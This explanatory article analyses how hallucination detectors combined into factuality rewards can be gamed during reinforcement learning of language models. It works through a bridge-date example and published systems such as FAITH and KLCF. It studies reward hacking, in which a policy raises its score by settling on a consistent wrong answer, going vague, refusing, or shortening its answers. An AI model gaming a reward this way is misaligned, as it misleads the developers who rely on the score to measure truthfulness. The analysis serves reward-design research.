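# Gaming combined hallucination detectors when they are used as factuality rewards

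## What are the three hallucination checks, and how does a score become a training reward?

A factuality reward is a score that a training program gives a language model's response to estimate how true it is. Developers can compute it from the same automatic checks they use to catch false statements in finished models, and can combine several checks into one reward. Training then makes high-scoring responses more common. Whether true responses also become more common depends on how accurate the score remains as the model adapts to it.

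The false statements are usually called hallucinations. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines a hallucination as text that is fluent and grammatical but factually wrong or unsupported by outside evidence. The survey separates factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world (such as naming Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia), from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the user's instructions or with a text the user supplied. Factuality rewards deal with the first kind.

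A sentence can be partly hallucinated. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that the average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of the sentences contained both pieces that their source supported and pieces that it didn't. Much of the work on factuality therefore uses the claim as its unit, meaning a short statement of one piece of information that evidence can support or fail to support.

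Two of the checks depend on a model having no single fixed answer to a question. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, treats a model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, the words and word pieces from which it builds text. Given a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a random draw picks one, and the process repeats until the response is complete. A second run may therefore produce a different answer. In reinforcement learning, this distribution over responses is called the policy, and training changes it.

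To illustrate all three checks, suppose someone asks a model ten times when a certain bridge opened. The model answers 1912 five times, 1913 three times and 1915 twice. A reference document correctly gives the date as 1913.

### Self-consistency

Self-consistency is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. For the bridge it is 0.5 for 1912, 0.3 for 1913 and 0.2 for 1915.

The measure began as a way of choosing an answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, prompted models to write out their reasoning, sampled 40 solutions to each problem, set the reasoning aside and kept the final answer that came up most often:

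$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here $a_i$ is the final answer in sample $i$, $m$ is the number of samples, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the two answers match. The rationale for voting is that many sound lines of reasoning lead to the same right answer, while faulty ones tend to lead to different answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues also found that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy, so a low share could warn of a doubtful answer.

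Counting votes only works when answers are short enough to match. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) extended the idea to whole paragraphs in *SelfCheckGPT*. Their method takes one main response, samples more responses to the same prompt (20 in their experiments), and compares each sentence of the main response with each sample. They tried five ways to compare them. In the one that is easiest to describe, a language model judges whether each sample supports the sentence. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1, and the average over all samples is the sentence's hallucination score. Against the ten bridge answers, the sentence "The bridge opened in 1912" would score 0.5. The method only requires the ability to query a model, with no outside source or access to the model's internals.

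### Semantic entropy

Comparing answers word for word fails on free text because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer written differently. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) groups the samples by meaning, then measures how widely they spread across those groups.

Their program first samples several answers, ten in the main experiments. It then sorts the answers into groups, putting two together if each entails the other, that is, if the truth of either one guarantees the truth of the other in the context of the question. A language model makes that judgment. Entailment has to run in both directions because a more specific answer entails a vaguer one: "3 May 1912" entails "1912", but "1912" does not entail "3 May 1912". With the groups in place, the program computes the entropy

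$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of group $c$. In the full version, $p_c$ comes from the probabilities that the model assigned to the sampled texts. A developer who cannot see those probabilities can use a discrete version, in which $p_c$ is just the fraction of samples that landed in the group. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well.

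The bridge answers form three groups with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The three terms of the sum are 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32, so $H$ is 1.03 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give $\ln 10$, or 2.30.

Entropy depends on the whole spread of answers, whereas the self-consistency of an answer depends only on that answer's share. If the five answers other than 1912 had been five different years, the self-consistency of 1912 would still be 0.5, but the entropy would rise to 1.50. Entropy also has only one value per question, so all ten bridge responses share the value 1.03, including the three that are right.

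Farquhar and colleagues add steps for longer texts. They split a biography into claims, have a model write questions that each claim would answer, sample three new answers to each question, and average the entropies.

The method detected wrong answers well for its time, with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 pairings of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed on the raw text without grouping. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one, so random guessing would give 0.5. The grouping step can make mistakes, however. One model, asked when a television service launched, sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The program counted these as two meanings and flagged a correct answer.

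Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning another random draw might have given a different answer. When a model has learned a mistake from its training data and repeats it every time (a consistent error), the entropy is low. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not address these errors.

### Claim verification

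Claim verification checks a response against evidence from outside the model. A program splits the response into claims, retrieves documents relevant to each claim, and has a language model judge whether the documents support it. In the bridge example, this check accepts 1913 and rejects the other two years, regardless of how often each appeared.

| Answer | Samples out of ten | Self-consistency | Claim verification |
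|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 5 | 0.5 | Unsupported |
| 1913 | 3 | 0.3 | Supported |
| 1915 | 2 | 0.2 | Unsupported |

Min and colleagues designed FActScore around biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. A response's score is its factual precision, the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims:

$$P(y) = \frac{S(y)}{|A_y|}$$

where $A_y$ is the list of claims in response $y$ and $S(y)$ is how many of them the source supports. Min and colleagues chose "supported by a given source" over "true" on purpose, because sources can conflict and users differ in which ones they trust. Every claim carries equal weight. When human annotators did the checking, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which has a search engine attached, 71.5%. Annotation cost about four dollars per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automated version, whose estimates came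 within 2% of the human scores.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, describe its stages: it extracts claims with FActScore's prompt almost unchanged, rewrites each claim so that words like "he" or "the film" name what they refer to, and drops claims that seem not worth checking before it searches for evidence on the rest. SAFE also came with a new score, F1@K, which takes into account how much a response contains as well as how much of it holds up:

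$$R_K(y) = \min\!\left(\frac{S(y)}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P(y)\,R_K(y)}{P(y)+R_K(y)}$$

The number of supported claims, $S(y)$, is the response's detail level, and $K$ is the level needed for full recall. A response with no supported claims scores 0. If a response has ten claims, eight of them supported, its precision is 0.8; with $K = 16$, its recall is 0.5 and its F1@K is 0.62. The choice of $K$ can change the score considerably. *HalluLens* (2025), another hallucination benchmark, reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 at $K = 64$ and 66.4 at $K = 178$. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in that comparison, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 at $K = 64$.

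VeriScore keeps F1@K but changes how claims are extracted. Song and colleagues objected that FActScore and SAFE treat everything in a text as checkable, including opinions and hypothetical examples, and that SAFE splits sentences too finely. From one remark about a museum, SAFE extracted four overlapping claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place. VeriScore extracts only statements of a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it. It uses each claim as a search query and gives up to ten results to a language model, which judges the claim. Annotators who compared claim lists from VeriScore and SAFE preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

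In the VeriScore study, annotators checked 320 claims against search results and found 55% supported, about 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. Contradictions were so rare that Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive cases under the label "unsupported". When VeriScore is used as a reward, a true claim too obscure for the search to confirm therefore lowers a response's score as much as an invented one.

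### From a score to a reward

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) turned VeriScore into a live training signal. The original program took about two minutes per response, which was too slow to score responses during training. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the extraction, searches and judgments in parallel.

In reinforcement learning of this kind, nobody gives the model a correct answer to copy. The policy produces responses, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Chen and colleagues used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), work by the Chinese company DeepSeek on mathematical reasoning. For each question the policy samples a group of responses, 64 of them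 in DeepSeek's experiments. The reward function scores every response in the group. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean score from each individual score, and the difference is the response's advantage:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $N$ is the size of the group. Tokens in responses with a positive advantage become more likely, tokens in responses with a negative advantage become less likely, and a clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain by shifting a token's probability. The group mean does the job that a second neural network does in PPO, an older algorithm, where that network has to learn what reward to expect.

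If the ten bridge answers are the group and claim verification gives a reward of 1 for a supported answer and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is 0.3. Each response with the answer 1913 has an advantage of +0.7 and each of the others has −0.3, so the next version of the model produces that answer somewhat more often. DeepSeek's original formula also divides by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.46, which would make the advantages +1.53 and −0.65. Chen and colleagues omit this division.

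*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, explains that the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with the others for the same prompt. If all ten responses earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the score provides no training signal. Semantic entropy has this problem because all ten responses share the single value 1.03, so subtracting the mean leaves zero. A designer who wants to reward low entropy has to convert it into something that differs between responses, such as the share of samples that fall into the response's own group.

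A related limitation affects long responses, because standard GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a paragraph has nine true claims and one false claim, training raises or lowers the probability of all ten together. The algorithm can isolate the false claim only by comparing many such paragraphs.

GRPO includes one more term, a penalty that holds the policy near its starting point. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

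$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. The algorithm estimates the divergence, multiplies it by a small coefficient (0.04 in DeepSeek's experiments) and subtracts the result from the quantity it maximises. This penalises the policy for drifting into text that the reference model would almost never produce.

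However, the penalty does not depend on whether an answer is true. If the shares in the bridge example are the reference model's probabilities, a policy that always answers 1913 is $\ln(1/0.3)$, or 1.20 nats, from the reference, while one that always answers 1912 is only $\ln(1/0.5)$, or 0.69 nats, away. Settling on 1912, the wrong year, brings a smaller penalty because the reference model gave that year more often.

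### Detecting errors and rewarding a model for passing

Li and colleagues define a detector's task over responses from a model with fixed parameters. All the detector accuracy figures above were measured on such models. The AUROC of 0.790 describes how well semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones when nobody was training the models to lower their entropy. These figures vary even between fixed models. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on four small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Self-consistency reached an AUROC of 0.638, while semantic entropy gave higher hallucination scores to correct responses than to incorrect ones.

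Training on a detector's score changes the responses that the detector has to judge. The algorithm makes high-scoring responses more common, whatever the reason for their scores, and after enough updates the detector is scoring a mix of responses on which nobody measured its accuracy. Evaluations of detectors and models deliberately exclude some of these responses. Li and colleagues exclude abstentions, such as "I don't know", when they score detectors, and FActScore averages only over the prompts that a model answers. A training program must either give an abstention a reward or leave it out of training, and either choice affects what the model learns.

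Reward hacking is the raising of the measured reward without improvement in what the reward was meant to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put a stricter version into mathematics. They call the measured reward the proxy and the intended one the true reward, and write $J(\pi)$ for the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns. The pair of rewards is hackable if two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ exist such that

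$$J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi) > J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi')$$

Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. This proxy reward ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. The bridge example also has two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders, if the proxy is self-consistency and the true reward is accuracy. The starting policy has an average self-consistency of $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$ and is right 30% of the time. A policy that always answers 1912 has a self-consistency of 1 and is never right.

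Skalse and colleagues also proved that, if all randomised policies are allowed, any proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is hackable, except in the trivial case where one of the two rewards is constant. No detector ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, so the theorem covers every factuality reward built from one. However, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability does not determine whether training will make the policy better or worse.

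Even a detector whose scores correlate strongly with the truth before training can fail as a reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) shows that optimising a proxy can break the correlation that held under the original policy and leave the model with a lower true reward than it had before training. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes as the tendency of a metric to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

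When Chen and colleagues trained a model on factual precision alone, its responses became much shorter and less detailed, because a response with a single correct fact gets the same perfect precision as one with fifty correct facts and is far easier to produce. To counter this, they added terms for detail and relevance to the reward.

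## How are the checks combined into one reward, and what does that reward favour?

Self-consistency and semantic entropy miss errors that a model makes consistently, while claim verification rejects true claims that a search cannot confirm. Because the checks make different mistakes, a developer might combine them into one reward. The developer then needs an aggregation rule, a formula that turns the checks' scores into one number. The choice of rule affects which answers training makes more common.

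### Aggregation rules

Most rules for combining the checks need scores on a common scale, with 0 as the worst and 1 as the best. Self-consistency and claim verification already use this scale. High semantic entropy signals doubt, and its maximum depends on the number of samples. For ten samples, $1 - H/\ln 10$ converts it to the common scale. The bridge question has an entropy of 1.03, which gives an entropy score of 0.55. The correct answer, 1913, scores 0.3 on self-consistency, 0.55 on entropy and 1 on claim verification.

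The simplest rule is a weighted mean:

$$r = \sum_k w_k s_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

where $s_k$ is the response's score on check $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that check. With equal weights, 1913 earns 0.62. A high score on one check can make up for a low score on another. *EvidenceRL* (2026), a method for training models to base their answers on retrieved evidence, uses a weighted sum of this kind. It adds a format score, a correctness score and a grounding score, which measures whether the evidence supports the model's reasoning and counts double. If correctness runs from 0 to 1, a well-formatted wrong answer with fully supported reasoning earns 3 of the 4 available points. A well-formatted right answer on which the evidence is neutral also earns 3.

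One stricter rule uses the minimum of the scores as the reward, and another uses their product. The reward for the answer 1913 is 0.3 under the minimum and 0.17 under the product. Under both rules, a zero on any check makes the reward zero.

A veto lets one failed check cancel everything else. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) applies a veto to claims: a verifier compares the response with retrieved documents, and the reward is 0 if it finds an error and 1 otherwise. In *MARCH* (2026), one copy of the model writes an answer, another extracts its claims, and a third checks them against the documents. Any mismatch penalises the whole response. A paragraph with nine true claims and one false claim has a factual precision of 0.9, but under a veto it gets the same low reward as a paragraph that is entirely invented. *Only Say What You Know* calls the veto a sparse but robust signal. In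 GRPO, a group in which every response contains an error provides no signal.

Gating is a softer arrangement in which one score sets the weight of another:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda(r_{\text{task}})\, r_{\text{fact}}$$

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, describes a gate of this form. $r_{\text{task}}$ measures how well the response meets the medical task, $r_{\text{fact}}$ is a penalty for hallucinated claims, and $\lambda$ scales the penalty according to the task score.

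Choosing weights is hard because the scores do not share a unit. An entropy score of 0.55 does not indicate the same amount of doubt as a self-consistency score of 0.55. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, avoided weights. They had a model write two similar summaries of a document, scored each with two factuality metrics that take little compute, and kept the pair only if both metrics scored the same summary higher. They trained the model on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), an algorithm that learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Factuality improved in all the model families they tried.

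The same filter would work less well if the two metrics were self-consistency and claim verification. In the bridge example, both score 1913 above 1915, so the filter keeps that pair. They rank 1912 and 1913 in opposite orders, because the wrong year is the more common one, so the filter drops that pair. It would therefore discard the comparisons in which the model's most common answer is wrong, and those are the ones that could correct the model.

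### Frozen and live checks

Self-consistency and semantic entropy depend on a model's samples, so a designer has to decide which version of the model to sample. A frozen check samples a copy whose parameters stay fixed, usually the model before training, while a live check samples the current policy.

Live checks need little extra compute in GRPO because the algorithm already samples a group of responses to each question. *DEEPO* (2026), a method for models that handle images as well as text, estimates semantic entropy from that group without further samples. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) compares each step of a model's reasoning with the other responses in the group and uses the model being trained to judge whether they agree, so both the samples and the judge change during training.

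*Features as Rewards* (2026) takes the frozen approach. Its reward comes from a detector that reads the internal activations of the original model, Gemma-3-12B, rather than those of the copy in training. Activations are the numbers a model's layers compute while processing text. Training therefore can't raise the reward by altering the activations directly, though it can still change the text.

In the bridge example, a frozen self-consistency check gives 1912 a score of 0.5 and 1913 a score of 0.3, however often the new policy produces either one, so the starting model's most common answer always scores highest. Under a live check, an answer's score rises as the policy produces it more often, and reaches 1 once the policy has settled on it. This can make the policy collapse onto one answer.

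### Scores that every response shares

Semantic entropy belongs to a question, so it gives all responses in a group the same score. Suppose the reward of response $i$ is $s_i + g$, where $s_i$ is its own score and $g$ is a term shared by the group. Subtracting the group mean gives

$$A_i = (s_i + g) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(s_j + g) = s_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_j$$

and $g$ disappears. Dividing by the standard deviation does not bring it back, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the spread unchanged.

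With equal weights, the bridge answers 1912, 1913 and 1915 receive rewards of 0.35, 0.62 and 0.25. The group mean is 0.41, so the advantages are −0.06, +0.21 and −0.16. Removing the entropy score while keeping the other two weights at one third would lower every reward by 0.18 and leave the advantages unchanged, so giving semantic entropy a third of the weight in a mean adds nothing to the training signal.

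If the reward is instead the product $g \times s_i$, the advantage is also multiplied by $g$, so training takes smaller steps on questions with high entropy but moves in the same direction. Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation cancels this factor. Under the minimum, $g$ caps the reward, so no bridge answer can receive a reward above 0.55, however well it does on the other checks.

In *SEED-GRPO*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the scaling effect on purpose. They train on mathematics problems with known answers, give each response 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and subtract the group mean to get the advantage. They then multiply the advantage by a factor that shrinks as semantic entropy grows, so entropy changes the size of the update but not which responses are reinforced. Their rationale is that large updates are riskier on problems the model cannot yet solve reliably.

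Entropy can also be used to score individual responses. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) trains a model without known answers, rewarding each response more when it belongs to a high-probability group of responses with the same meaning. Training makes responses in common groups more common, which lowers entropy. The method also skips questions whose entropy is above one threshold or below another, partly because a model could otherwise raise its reward by settling on a confident wrong answer.

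Claim verification can cancel out of the calculation, as entropy does. When no response in a group is right, verification gives all of them 0, and the zeros cancel. Live self-consistency is then the only score that still differs between responses, and it favours the most common wrong answer. Verification therefore has the least influence on the questions the model is least likely to get right. With ten samples per group, the zeros cancel in about 3% of groups for the bridge question, which the model answers correctly 30% of the time. If it were right only 1% of the time, this would happen in 90% of groups.

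### Five policies for the bridge question

The table compares five policies under live checks and equal weights. Each reward is calculated by applying the aggregation rule to each of ten responses and then averaging the results.

| Policy | Self-consistency | Entropy score | Claim verification | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current mixture | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
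| Always "1912" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "1913" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always "in the 1910s" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always "I don't know" | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.67 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

Averaging the three checks gives a policy that is never right a higher reward (0.67) than one that is right 30% of the time (0.41), because two of the checks measure agreement and the first policy's perfect agreement outweighs its failed verification. If self-consistency and entropy have equal weights, claim verification needs more than 64% of the total weight to reverse this ranking. Using the minimum or the product instead of the mean reverses it without any tuning.

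Every formula for combining the checks, whether a mean, minimum, product, veto or gate, gives "1913" and "in the 1910s" the same reward, because both answers get the same three scores. A document that dates the opening to 1913 supports both, and a policy that always gives the same answer has perfect agreement. A designer could break the tie only by measuring something else, such as how specific the answer is.

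A frozen self-consistency check might measure that, depending on how it compares answers. If it counts matches, "in the 1910s" scores 0, because none of the ten original samples gives that answer. If it uses SelfCheckGPT's test, which checks whether each sample supports the statement, the vague answer would score 1, because every sampled year falls in that decade, while the correct answer would score only 0.3.

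The table ranks finished policies, while GRPO updates a policy in small steps by comparing responses within a group. From the current mixture, the mean rule gives 1913 the highest advantage, so early updates would favour the right year even though "always 1912" scores better than the mixture as a whole. Training can't reinforce a vague answer until the model produces one. If one of the five 1912 responses had been "in the 1910s" instead, its advantage would be +0.13, compared with +0.20 for 1913, and training would make both more likely.

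"I don't know" contains no factual claims, so its factual precision is zero divided by zero, and the refusal's score depends on what value the program assigns to that. If the program assigns 0, refusing earns as much as always giving the wrong year. If it assigns 1, refusing ties with the correct answer.

Published rewards differ in how they treat responses that make no claims. When Chen and colleagues trained on VeriScore, they divided the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus 1, which gives a response without claims a precision of 0. The veto in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* preserves abstentions, on the ground that a model should admit when it lacks knowledge. How responses without claims are scored can greatly change a model's measured precision. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) scored a model whose answers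 were often too short to contain a claim. Its average precision was 0.101 when these responses counted as 0, and 0.781 when they were left out.

### FAITH

FAITH is the closest published system to a combination of all three checks. It uses a form of consistency, semantic entropy and retrieved documents. In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, on short factual questions with known ("gold") answers.

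For each question, the starting model first gives six answers. FAITH calculates the semantic entropy of the six and the share that match the gold answer. It calls this share "consistency", but it is an estimate of accuracy, since six identical wrong answers have a consistency of 0. FAITH uses the two numbers to assign the question to one of four "knowledge states".

| | All six answers mean the same | The answers differ |
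|---|---|---|
| At least one is right | Has knowledge, honest | Has knowledge, not honest |
| None is right | Lacks knowledge, honest | Lacks knowledge, not honest |

"Honest" here means only that the answers agree. In the bridge example, the current mixture has the knowledge but is not honest. A model that always answers 1912 and one that always answers "I don't know" both lack the knowledge but count as honest, so a consistent error and a consistent refusal fall into the same state.

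Dong and colleagues chose six samples because, if a model gives an answer it knows at least half the time, its chance of missing six times in a row is at most $0.5^6$, or 1.6%. They therefore take six misses as evidence of missing knowledge. However, they also sample at a temperature of 0.2. Temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results, so a low temperature makes the most likely token even more likely. If the year of the bridge's opening were a single token, a temperature of 0.2 would raise the share of 1912 from 50% to 92%. All six samples would then be 1912 about 60% of the time, compared with less than 2% at a temperature of 1. FAITH puts a different worked example into each of the six prompts, which should restore some variety, but the low temperature still makes models look more certain and less knowledgeable than they would at ordinary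 settings.

Training then proceeds in stages. The program writes the knowledge state into the prompt in words, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to produce the gold answer from the question and the state. Next comes reinforcement learning with PPO. The reward has two parts:

$$r(x, y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ matches the gold answer}] + u(\text{state of } x)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ is the response, and $u$ is +2, +1, −1 or −2. A separate reward model learns to predict this sum, and PPO trains the policy on its predictions. The knowledge states come from the starting model and stay fixed throughout, so both sampling checks are frozen.

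The uncertainty term $u$ depends only on the question, which limits what it can do. PPO doesn't subtract a group mean, but a similar cancellation applies on average. The probabilities of all responses to a question add up to 1, so for any such term

$$\sum_y u(x)\, \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = u(x)\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = u(x)\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

where $\nabla$ is the change with respect to the model's parameters. A bonus for every response pushes all of their probabilities up at once, and since they have to sum to 1, the pushes cancel. What remains is the reward for matching the gold answer. The term can still influence training through errors in the reward model, which may predict different bonuses for different responses to the same question.

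The formula also provides no incentive to refuse. "I don't know" does not match the gold answer, so it earns the same reward as a wrong answer to the same question, and a guess might earn more.

Retrieval is used only after the reward has been applied, when a separately trained model receives the policy's answer with three Wikipedia passages and either keeps or changes the answer. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, 87% of its changes turned a wrong answer into a right one. On SciQ, a set of science questions, it did more harm than good. In one case, the policy had correctly named the French Open as the Grand Slam tournament that Pete Sampras did not win in the twentieth century, but the passages focused on his 1996 defeat at Wimbledon, and the correction model changed the answer to Wimbledon.

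Dong and colleagues report two measures, precision and truthfulness. Precision here is the share of right answers among questions the model is judged to know, which differs from factual precision. Truthfulness is the share of all questions that are either known and answered correctly or unknown and refused. The table gives averages for Llama3-8B on the three question sets used in training.

| Stage | Precision | Truthfulness |
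|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 72.27 | 44.54 |
| With PPO | 73.79 | 45.69 |
| With PPO and retrieval | 74.26 | 45.73 |

Supervised training alone beat the strongest competing method, which reached 71.33 and 44.03. PPO added 1.52 points of precision, and retrieval added another 0.47. On Mistral-7B, PPO added 0.58 points, and retrieval slightly lowered average precision.

PPO added 1.15 points of truthfulness in FAITH but only 0.44 in a rival method with a plain right-or-wrong reward, and Dong and colleagues credit FAITH's two-part reward for the difference. But the rival method also expresses uncertainty in the prompt as numbers, while FAITH uses words, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. Given the cancellation, a better test would be to train FAITH with and without $u$.

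Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce FAITH by training Llama-3-8B through every stage except the retrieval correction. Across four sets of questions, PPO raised precision by an average of 0.33 points, compared with 1.20 in the published results. Precision rose by 1.39 points on SciQ but fell by 0.60 on TriviaQA. The average reward rose only slightly, from −0.37 near the start to −0.34 at the end. The PPO run used only 10,000 of the 93,904 training prompts, so a longer run might have gained more.

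The reproduced model refused no questions on three sets and 0.03% of questions on the fourth, even though the system classified between 17% and 56% of the questions as unknown to the model. Its truthfulness score was therefore just its accuracy.

Amatya and colleagues also trained a version on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and asked it for biographies. The untrained model wrote 274 words on average. The average fell to 3 words after supervised fine-tuning and stayed at 3 after PPO. The supervised data, which consists of short gold answers, is a more likely cause than reward hacking, because the collapse happened before the reward was in use. But the reward did nothing to reverse it. A three-word answer gives a checker very little to reject, and the reward's answer matching accepts a fragment of the gold answer as correct.

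### KLCF

FAITH handles short answers, while *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes KLCF, a system with a combined reward for long ones. KLCF rewards a model for stating knowledge already contained in a frozen base model. It uses retrieval only once, before reinforcement learning begins.

To prepare, KLCF samples eight responses to each question from the base model and extracts their claims. It retrieves ten Wikipedia documents for each claim, and a verifier labels the claim as supported, refuted or undecided. The supported claims, without duplicates and unimportant items, become a checklist for the question. The supported and refuted claims together train a small truthfulness model to score a claim between 0 and 1 without looking anything up. KLCF uses the eight samples only to collect facts and does not measure self-consistency, since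 a true claim that appears in one sample can enter the checklist as easily as one that appears in all eight.

During training, the program compares each new response with the checklist and counts the items that the response states correctly ($N_c$), contradicts ($N_x$) or leaves out ($N_m$). These counts and the truthfulness model give three scores:

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{N_c}{N_c + N_x + N_m}, \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{N_c}{N_c + N_x}, \qquad R_{\text{truth}} = \text{average score of the claims}$$

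KLCF takes a weighted mean of the three scores and adds smaller terms for style, length and format. All three scores vary between responses, so none of them cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. Scoring a response without any searches took 2.0 seconds, compared with 10.9 seconds for VeriScore.

The weights on the checks largely determined what the model learned. Li, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, with several settings. The LongWiki test in the table requires long answers about Wikipedia topics.

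| Weights for recall, precision and truthfulness | FActScore | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.8% | 0.661 | 0.435 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 48.8% | 0.678 | 0.424 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 61.2% | 0.681 | 0.552 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 69.6% | 0.369 | 0.724 |

With the truthfulness score alone, the model had the highest FActScore but lost almost half of its recall. With the checklist alone, it covered slightly more facts and made slightly more errors than before training. The mixed setting improved both recall and precision, so in this case combining scores prevented a failure that one of them caused alone. It worked because leaving out facts lowers recall and adding doubtful ones lowers truthfulness. Self-consistency and semantic entropy don't counteract each other this way, since both reward agreement.

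KLCF also shows how a small change in a formula can alter the reward for a refusal. The standard version gives a response without claims a truthfulness score of 0. Li, Wang and colleagues also tested a variant that scores only the claims the checklist does not cover, and gives a 1 if there are none. A refusal makes no claims, so under this variant it would earn the full truthfulness score and, at the preferred weights, half of the factual reward.

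Some honest attempts would get a lower reward than a refusal. Suppose a response states 20% of the checklist correctly, contradicts another 20%, and has an average truthfulness score of 0.5. Its factual reward is 0.425, below the refusal's 0.5. This is a weakness in the formula rather than an observed failure, since the variant improved factuality in the experiments.

The frozen base model limits what KLCF can teach. Checking against Wikipedia removes many of the base model's errors, but the checklist includes only facts that the base model produced in its eight samples. Li, Wang and colleagues accept this as a trade-off of teaching a model to express what it knows. The truthfulness model is also limited, because it was trained on the base model's claims but scores those of a policy that moves away from the base model as training continues.

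### Which combinations have researchers tested?

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on a single reward that combines self-consistency, semantic entropy and claim verification, though the components have been available for some time. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) scored claims either against reference texts or by the model's own confidence, and used the scores to decide which of two responses to prefer, but it treated the two scoring methods as alternative ways of building training data. *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (2026) also lists entropy-based and consistency-based training as separate methods to compare.

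Researchers have mostly paired a sampling check with known answers. *SEED-GRPO* and *DEEPO* use semantic entropy alongside rewards for correct answers. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) adds a score for agreement in meaning to a score for correctness, aiming to group right answers tightly and keep wrong ones scattered. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* measures how well a reasoning step agrees with the other responses, and weights each comparison by whether the other response's final answer earned a reward. *EvidenceRL* pairs retrieved evidence with correctness and has no sampling check. None of these experiments combines a sampling check with retrieval-based claim verification in one reward.

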